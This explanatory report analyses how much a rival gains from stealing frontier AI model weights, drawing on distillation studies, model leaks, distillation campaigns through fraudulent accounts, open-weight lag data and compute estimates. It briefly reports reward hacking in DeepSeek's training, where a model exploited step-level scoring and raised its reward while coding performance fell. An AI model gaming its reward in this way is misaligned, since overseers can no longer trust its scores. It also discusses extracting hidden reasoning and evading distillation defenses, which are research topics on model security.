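- Students may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, particularly where they need to recall many facts.
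- A developer can keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers.
- Distillation probably can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build the training tasks and do that work.

The third caveat does not apply to a thief, who has the teacher model regardless of what the developer decides to sell. The other three apply to a thief as much as to a customer.

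### Whether the weights help more than an account

A customer who trains a model on answers from a paid service sees only text. Someone with the weights can also read the probability the model gives to every possible next token, as often as their chips allow. After "The meeting is on", for example, the stolen model might give Monday a probability of 0.4, Tuesday 0.3 and the other days smaller amounts, while a customer might see only "Monday".

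If *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's, the student's training tries to minimise the following sum over the whole vocabulary:

loss = −Σ *p* log *q*

A customer who trains on the one token it has seen minimises −log *q* for that token. Averaged over many answers from the teacher, this gives the same loss as training on the teacher's full probabilities. The student's goal is therefore the same in both cases, but someone with the weights can read those probabilities directly instead of estimating them from many samples.

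Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied training on full probabilities in detail in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of text. They then fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will do from its size, the amount of text and the quality of its teacher. They also compared distillation with ordinary pretraining, where a model learns from the text alone.

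Distillation was a better use of computing power than ordinary pretraining only under two conditions. First, the teacher had to exist already or have other uses, because training one for a single student took more computing power than it saved. Second, the computing power used to train the student had to stay below a limit that rises with the student's size. Above that limit, ordinary pretraining did at least as well. A thief meets the first condition automatically, because the stolen model can serve as the teacher. The second depends on what the thief wants to build. A small, cheap model for everyday use might benefit a lot, but the benefit runs out at the very large amounts of computing power a company usually needs to train a new frontier model.

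Busbridge and colleagues also found that a better teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it well. A thief with a weak model of its own might therefore get less from the best stolen checkpoint than from a moderately good one. But some students outperformed their teachers, so a teacher's ability isn't a strict limit. All of these results are about predicting ordinary English web text and may not carry over to reasoning, where DeepSeek got large gains from a comparatively small amount of carefully chosen material.

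*DeepSeek-R1* describes fine-tuning the R1 students on written examples, so those gains did not depend on R1's full output probabilities. A customer could have collected similar text if the service showed the model's reasoning. Epoch AI, however, describes the students as having learned from the full probabilities.

Many services no longer show a model's complete reasoning. OpenAI withholds what it calls protected reasoning, which its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the model's internal record for working through a task. The report warns that this record can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI published a test of how much difference withholding it makes. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI trained two groups of student models from the same starting model. One group learned from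 the teacher model's complete reasoning, and the other from the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first group generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) adds that this advantage remained after a light round of reinforcement learning.

A longer round of reinforcement learning might remove the advantage of training on hidden reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that after further reinforcement learning, student models gained as much from data easily obtained through existing services as from the full hidden reasoning. This and OpenAI's result don't necessarily conflict, because the outcome may depend on the amount of later training. If this finding holds, stealing the weights gives a capable rival less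 of an advantage over a paying customer than OpenAI's test suggests.

Extracting a model's reasoning through a service may be getting harder, however. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These protections don't matter to someone running their own copy, who can also generate the data cheaply. DeepSeek created its fine-tuning data with models it held itself, using about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000.

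The experiments don't establish how much of an advantage holding the weights gives. OpenAI compared complete reasoning with summaries, and Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary pretraining. A direct test would train identical students from one frontier teacher, some on its full probabilities and others on its text, then give them all the same reinforcement learning.

### Working out how the developer made the model

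A rival that wants to build the next model may gain more from learning how the current one was trained than from having its weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a long paper about its training, and the paper contains much that would be hard to discover from the weights alone.

During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer after 8,200 steps, and the model's scores jumped. In the final stage of R1's training, which ran for 1,700 steps, DeepSeek waited until the last 400 to reward answers that people would find helpful, because using that reward for longer risked teaching the model to raise its score without getting better. In one case, the reward rose while performance in programming contests fell. DeepSeek also removed about six million texts from its mathematics data because they overlapped with test questions.

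The paper also describes experiments that failed. DeepSeek tried scoring each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, but steps were hard to define and check, and the model learned to exploit the scoring. The company also tried a search method like the one behind the Go program AlphaGo. The search tended to get stuck because a text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. A thief with only R1's weights might well spend months on either idea.

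Testing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data it was trained on. OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology-related datasets when it pretrained gpt-oss, but not when it pretrained o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. After Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini further training comparable to gpt-oss's, the two models also scored similarly on biology tests. A thief who had both sets of weights and ran the same tests would have had no reason to suspect that the training data differed.

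It is easier to get hints about which other models a developer learned from. Epoch AI describes a technique that finds words and phrases a model uses unusually often and compares them with those of other models to build something like a family tree. On this evidence, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how far to trust the method, which needs only the model's answers and so doesn't require stolen weights. Models also sometimes repeat passages of their training text, but these don't show how the developer chose, cleaned and combined trillions of words.

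A skilled team can sometimes reconstruct a method without any weights. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, academic researchers who knew only the broad outline of its architecture built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold was clearly weaker, scoring 80.3% against 90.2% on a standard comparison, though Epoch AI estimates that its training took about half as much computation. AlphaFold 2's weights would have given the team an exact list of tensors and a finished system to test their ideas against, but they would still have had to work out the training method.

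Having the model can even make learning the method less urgent. Copying R1 worked so much better for DeepSeek's small models that a company under pressure to release something useful would choose copying. It would then have a good product but little experience with the kind of training that produced the original model, leaving it poorly placed to build a model that no one else has.

### The step that nobody has tested

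The largest model in the Busbridge study has less than a hundredth as many weights as the stolen model in the memory example. DeepSeek's R1 dates from January 2025 and gpt-oss from August 2025, and both are well behind today's best models. These differences could bias the results in either direction. Larger models responded better to reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's trials, so a thief might gain more from a frontier checkpoint than these experiments suggest. But frontier developers now put far more effort into post-training than DeepSeek did then, so a thief may have less room to improve the model.

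DeepSeek and OpenAI also had advantages that a thief would lack, because they were retraining their own models with the original code, suitable training tasks and colleagues who had built the system. DeepSeek's eight days of reinforcement learning therefore cover only the training itself. Adapting a stolen model would also take preparation time, which none of these experiments measured.

The experiments show people improving a model or copying it into a smaller one. None shows anyone using another developer's checkpoint to build a successor better than anything that developer has, which is where the level and snapshot claims differ most. A fair test would give two equally good teams the same chips, data and deadline, and give only one of them a frontier checkpoint. If the team with the checkpoint built a better model in half the time, theft could double a rival's relative pace, but if both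 teams took equally long, the weights would have added nothing to it.

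## What happened when weights were published, leaked or imitated

Whenever a company publishes its weights, it starts a rough, unplanned test of what a rival would gain from a stolen checkpoint. Every rival gets the same checkpoint on the same day, usually with a paper and working code, and outsiders can follow what they do with it. If having a model's weights were enough to catch up with its developer and stay level, companies that publish their best weights should struggle to stay ahead of the companies that download them.

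### Building on a published model

The best-documented recipient is Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. In March 2026 it launched a coding model, Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the two had an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement that Willison (2026) copied onto his blog.

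Moonshot had released K2.5 on 27 January, so Cursor took less than eight weeks to turn it into a finished product, and presumably spent much of that time on training. This is some of the best public evidence on how long adapting a model takes, though the case was an easy one because Cursor had a published architecture, working code and a hosting company that could already run the model.

Cursor also put far more computing into the model than Moonshot had. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. (The Decoder reports that he said a quarter of the pretraining, which is a slightly different quantity.) Cursor released Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi checkpoint, in May, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the computing at 85%. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained K2.5 with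 about 5.8 trillion trillion operations. If Cursor counted in the same way, it added about 33 trillion trillion, half of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the whole of GPT-5. The free checkpoint saved Cursor only about a seventh of the computing, though it also spared the company from having to learn how to pretrain a very large model.

Cursor trained its model with ordinary methods. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Cursor first continued pretraining on a large collection of code. It then used reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of its own coding software, rewarding the model for short and elegant answers as well as correct ones.

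The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal benchmark, compared with 44.2 for the previous Composer, 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A company's own benchmark deserves some suspicion, but Composer 2.5 also came third on an independent index of coding agents run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and first on one of the index's harder software tests. Cursor had therefore probably overtaken Moonshot at coding and come close to OpenAI and Anthropic.

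That supports the level claim, within limits. Composer handles only text, Cursor built it for one kind of work, and customers can use it only inside Cursor's editor. Moonshot had also moved on, releasing K2.6 in April, a month before Cursor shipped its second model based on K2.5, and showing K3 by July. Although Cursor had got so much out of Moonshot's weights, it still decided that it needed its own. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's announcement that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing in total.

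Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used Kimi differently in making Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data from existing open models, including K2.5, in the last phase of training. By the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's account, Inkling relied on Kimi much less than a model built on it would. Thinking Machines did its own pretraining, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The open models supplied examples for the first round of fine-tuning, but most of the computing after pretraining went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

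Inkling did not reach the frontier. In a description quoted on Willison's blog, Thinking Machines says that Inkling isn't the strongest model available, open or closed, and recommends it as a base for customers to adapt. The company could have downloaded any open model and continued from there, but it chose to spend its money on pretraining, perhaps because it wanted to own the whole process and learn from it.

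Rivals have overtaken companies that publish weights, and Meta is the clearest case. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights and was then about the best open model. Five months later DeepSeek's V3 beat it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's technical report, after a training run that took about a tenth as many chip-hours. DeepSeek had acknowledged in an early paper that the detailed design of its first language model largely followed Meta's LLaMA. Moonshot later modelled the architecture of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's V3, and by January 2026 its K2.5 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's V3.2 on Epoch AI's index.

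In both cases the follower trained its own model from scratch instead of continuing to train its rival's checkpoint. It drew on the design published in a paper and on what it had worked out for itself. This fits both Banerjee's view that little can be learned from the weights alone and Greenblatt's worry about thieves who take the algorithmic secrets too.

This evidence is hard to apply directly to theft because publication gives everyone the same file, so no single rival gains on the others. The companies best able to exploit a checkpoint (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) usually have something better already and no reason to start from Kimi. Developers also rarely publish their best model when they can sell it. The record therefore shows what happens when everyone gets a model some months behind the frontier, but it has no example of one strong rival getting the newest frontier model.

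### Three leaks

In the public leaks, someone took or passed on a model that its developer had meant to control. The models were small, but the leaks show how quickly outsiders can start using a leaked file and what happened to the developer afterward.

Meta announced its first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to all four on the message board 4chan. Meta had already published a paper on the models and the code to run them, so the architecture was already public.

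Outsiders put the models to use within days. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. In the same week a Stanford group presented Alpaca, which it had made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Meta had intended LLaMA for groups like Stanford's, so this work did not depend on the leak. At the end of March another university group released Vicuna, which it had trained for about $300 on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared.

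A year after the leak, Meta had published Llama 2 and was weeks from releasing Llama 3. Nobody who had downloaded the leaked files had used them to build anything that threatened Meta's position. Meta may even have gained, because the tools that hobbyists wrote for the leaked models also worked with the later ones. But Meta earns its money from advertising, and LLaMA was not a frontier model. OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak.

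**Mistral's "Miqu", 2024.** In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu, with 70 billion weights, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It did so well on informal tests that people suspected it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on X and said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 and had finished pretraining in September 2023, on the day it released its first open model. The leaked model was therefore about four months old.

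The files stored each weight in only a few bits, a format meant for running the model. Hobbyists converted them back into a format suited to training, losing some precision, then fine-tuned the result and blended it with other models. One of the blends, Midnight Miqu, became popular for writing fiction. Mistral launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, about four weeks after the leak, and a second version in July. By January 2025 the leaked model interested mainly enthusiasts, and Mistral had raised another €600 million.

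**NovelAI's image generator, 2022.** NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that writes stories and draws pictures. It launched a generator for anime-style images on 3 October 2022, and three days later an intruder broke into its code repositories. The image models and source code soon circulated on file-sharing networks. Of the three leaks, this is the closest to the theft Greenblatt has in mind, in which the thief takes the know-how along with the weights.

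Within days, the most popular free program for running such models could load the leaked files. Anyone with a good graphics card could then produce much the same pictures without paying NovelAI, and hobbyists mixed the leaked model into many of the anime models they shared over the following months. NovelAI was still selling subscriptions a year later, and it released a second version of the generator in October 2023 and a third in November. Outsiders can't tell how many customers it lost in between. *CloakLM* argues that a competitor who obtains the model eliminates its maker's advantage, which implies that the leak should have put NovelAI out of business. The leaked copy's uncertain legal status, however, would have deterred any company that wanted to sell access openly, but would matter much less to a foreign government.

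Two of these three developers had themselves built on published weights. NovelAI had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image model released less than two months before NovelAI's generator went on sale, and Mistral had started from Llama 2. Mistral is the better example of what a capable rival can do with a checkpoint, since its retrained model was clearly better than the original and Meta didn't match it until Llama 3. But two of Mistral's three founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta and brought that know-how with them, so the weights were only part of the reason for its success.

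In each leak, the developer had a better model within about a year (within a month in Mistral's case), and those using the leaked model fell behind unless they switched to a newer one. This is only weak evidence that a stolen checkpoint transfers just one snapshot. The largest leaked model had 70 billion weights, compared with a trillion or more for some current models, and most people who used the leaked models had a few graphics cards and no plan to compete. None of these models could have done much AI research either. The record also covers only leaks that became public, so it would not include a frontier model that a state had stolen and used quietly.

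### Copying through customer accounts

A rival without the weights can still train on a model's answers. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this, against its terms of service. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accounts belonged to reseller networks, one of which ran more than 20,000 at once.

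The three campaigns differed greatly in size:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, use of computers, images |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to fine-tune its small models on R1's answers. The exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek come to less than a fifth of that figure, and those it attributes to MiniMax come to 16 times that figure. But the count can be misleading, because some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, serving as the judge in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Good judgements might be more useful than the same number of sample answers.

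Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

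A rival with working accounts can move to each new model as it comes out, as MiniMax quickly did, while a stolen checkpoint stays as it was when it was copied. An account gives the rival less than the weights would, and the developer can close it. A rival that expects to keep its access may still prefer it to one old checkpoint, and a rival with both could run the stolen model without limit and use the accounts to draw on newer ones.

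OpenAI has made a similar accusation. It told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

It is less clear whether such copying counts as theft. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Thinking Machines openly trained on Kimi's outputs, and nobody called that an attack. The Claude cases differ because they involved false accounts and violations of the terms of service.

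It is less clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security similarly says that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone, but this leaves open how much came from distillation. Anthropic published the number of exchanges but did not estimate how much they improved anyone's model. Measuring that would require comparing the same model trained with and without Claude's answers.

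Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls on chips, and argues in its post that the controls look ineffective only because distillation makes Chinese progress seem home-grown. The counts could still be right, and Anthropic's were specific, but these are reasons to treat the claim about distillation's effect as an interested party's opinion.

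How fast a thief would progress depends partly on how much distillation helps followers. If Anthropic is right, followers' pace depends heavily on access to the leader's models, and the leader could slow them by closing the accounts they use for distillation. Stealing the weights would then restore a rival's access, though only to the stolen model. If distillation matters less than Anthropic says, losing it would slow followers less, and stolen weights would help them less.

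### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the gap count back from an open-weight model's score to the first day a closed model scored as high. The sources differ mainly in the tests they use. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis that is meant to compare models over several years. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the same firm's better-known Intelligence Index, and Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) adds an average over 18 measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* brings together several comparisons, based on Epoch AI's own general index and on narrower tests. Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the cybersecurity comparison in detail.

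| Published | Source | What the tests cover | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General ability | 3.4 months |
| June 2026 | Dborin | Average of 18 measures | Just under 5 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
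| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | 3 months |

In Dborin's post, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this projection because the average gap across the 18 measures had stayed flat for the whole period. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. He used a different index, but an open model level with the frontier would be unlikely to appear three months behind on it.

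Much of the spread in estimated lags comes from the choice of tests. The lag is three or four months on general indexes, but about seven on tests of cybersecurity and spatial reasoning. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leaders scored well above that, at 171, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Followers may do best on the most widely watched tests. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and designing graphics, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. Closed models did best on those, but none was reliable enough to do the job.

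Benchmarks also become outdated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to judge all past models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. They add that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, despite the attention it got, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that brought Anthropic its revenue. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind on release and K3 was 95 days behind. The lag shrank by only five weeks, but by the time of K3 an open model could do the tasks that customers pay for.

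The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, and then it drops. Measuring on release days therefore gives a smaller gap than averaging over months, which is Epoch AI's method.

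The scores are rough. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index when it came out on 20 April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier. The confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could have been worse than GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, or better than GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model OpenAI had released by that day. Errors in the tests probably push many models' scores in the same direction, which would make comparisons between models less uncertain than this range implies, but a one-month difference between two estimates may well mean nothing.

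The lag also depends on who counts as a follower. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, nearly twice as far as Kimi. *Open-weight* and *Chinese* are therefore not interchangeable, although the best open models are currently Chinese. Two news reports on China give different measures of the gap, and both could be right. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the smallest on record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. The nine months are a forecast, and a 3% difference in scores might take anywhere from weeks to most of a year to make up, depending on how fast scores rise.

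As Raschka notes, the developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lags could be longer.

The newer figures change the earlier calculation of what a theft is worth. Suppose again that the checkpoint is one month old and that adaptation takes another month. A rival three months behind in general ability gains one month from the theft, which hardly justifies the effort. In cybersecurity, where the lag is six or seven months, the same theft gains four or five. A thief has more to gain in fields where imitation has worked badly, and more still from a model the developer has not released, because a rival can't have begun to imitate it.

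### How fast a model ages

The same lag in months is a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It measures length by how long a skilled human would need, and the tasks are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of the best models now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

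If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model that is *m* months behind can manage tasks that are shorter by a factor of

2^(*m* / 3.6)

The formula gives about 3.8 for a lag of seven months and about 1.5 for a lag of two months. The table applies it to a leader with a 27-hour horizon. The last column repeats the calculation with the doubling time of about seven months that METR (2026) gives for its original 2019–2025 data.

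| Lag behind the leader | Tasks shorter by a factor of | Follower's time horizon | Factor at the older, slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 18 hours | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours | 3.3 |

A theft that cut a rival's lag from seven months to two would raise the rival's time horizon from about 7 hours to about 18. If the thief did not improve the copy, the advantage would wear off quickly. Even if the copy was the best model in the world when it was stolen, the developer's newest model could handle tasks ten times as long a year later. At the older pace of progress, the factor would have been only about three, so a stolen checkpoint now falls behind roughly twice as fast.

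METR's doubling time seems more reliable than its time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the hours in the table are much less certain. If the 3.6-month figure is as stable as the doubling time in that analysis, the factor for a seven-month lag is between 3.4 and 4.5.

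A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship between length and difficulty is irregular mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, well below the horizons in the table, and close to regular above that range. The finding therefore weakens comparisons with models from a few years ago more than comparisons between a current model and one from last spring.

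A more serious objection is that METR's tasks may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks models managed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The horizon inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would imply. If the company figures better reflect real work, a stolen model would fall behind more slowly in practice than on METR's tests, and a rival holding a seven-month-old copy could be much nearer to the developer in everyday research than a factor of 3.8 suggests.

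## What the developer keeps: compute, staff and work in progress

A stolen copy falls behind only because the developer keeps building better models, and copying a file removes nothing the developer needs to do that. The developer still has its chips, staff, records and half-trained models. Outsiders can't easily judge what these are worth, but AI companies pay for most of them, and some of those costs are public.

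### Where the research money goes

Only a small part of an AI company's research computing goes into final training runs, which directly produce the models it releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the share at three companies. At OpenAI, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), it was 22.6% of $141 million and 12.3% of $216 million, respectively. The rest went to experiments, model-generated training data, other research and unreleased models.

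MiniMax and Z.ai joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their filings state what they spent on research computing. Denain and Wu took one year of that spending for each company and compared it with the models released over a year starting one quarter later. They priced each final run like this:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15–35% and a price of $1.50–3 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 operations on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, at 25% utilisation, takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 each.

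OpenAI's figure is less certain because it comes from press reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. Those documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure. If it had assumed three, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would account for 8% of it. Most of the final-run cost is for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. The highest chip count, duration and price together give $1.2 billion, and even then final runs would make up about a quarter of the total.

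MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. All these figures measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing.

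A thief may get more than a tenth of the value, because the finished model is a product of the experiments as well as the training run, and the thief pays for neither. But the developer keeps the records of the experiments, which help in building the next model. The thief would have to pay to repeat that work or get the knowledge some other way.

Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money spent developing a model goes to exploration, a competitor who learns what works can repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. In that case, followers should spend less on experiments and more on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question. More data may follow, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how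 they divide their compute.

### Whether cleverness can replace chips

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Epoch AI doubts that a company can make up for such a gap by inventing, copying or distilling, and its reasons also apply to someone who steals a checkpoint.

Scarce compute encourages invention. DeepSeek developed a training method that compares a group of answers with one another, and it has taken risks on frugal designs that a company with an enormous training run might avoid. But testing ideas at full size takes a lot of compute, and some ideas, including the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. Modern language models and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, which had the chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that many important improvements, such as a better way of encoding word positions, help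 even with very little compute. Its experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence of what a frontier developer has to test at full size, but they suggest that a shortage of chips slows research without stopping it.

Copying can be very fast. Several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of a very speculative figure for o1. But MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, which suggests that copying has not made experiments unnecessary.

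Distillation favours the follower most, though it probably only narrows the gap. Theft helps even more with the current model, because the thief doesn't have to train anything. For the next model, the thief faces the same ten-fold gap but has a better model to distil from.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers at the end of 2025. It counts all their chips, owned or rented, as Nvidia H100 equivalents. The table also includes one of the largest data centres in China, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The last column uses the earlier estimate that one copy of a model with 1.5 trillion weights needs at least 38 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, and assumes that every chip runs only copies of this model.

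| Holder | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Copies, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 46,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 42,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 31,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 26,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 16,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site (November 2026) | 81,000 | – | 2,100 |

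The American figures are almost a year old and certainly too low by now. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was three times its 2025 spending.

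Chinese developers publish much less, so the evidence about them is indirect. Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The United States as a whole has roughly seven times China's compute, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. That is consistent with Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, which puts China's AI buildout at 15–20% of American investment.

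The gap looks much smaller when measured by electrical power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States. But their count isn't limited to AI, and Chinese chips do less computing with the same electricity. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly half the figure for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

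### How many copies a thief could run

A thief with a site like Horinger could run about 2,100 copies of the stolen model, while Anthropic's 2025 fleet could have run 15 times as many. The thief also needs chips for its own experiments, and it can't use the chips that are running the stolen model. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. A rival with a fifteenth of the chips would have to divide much less compute between research and running the model.

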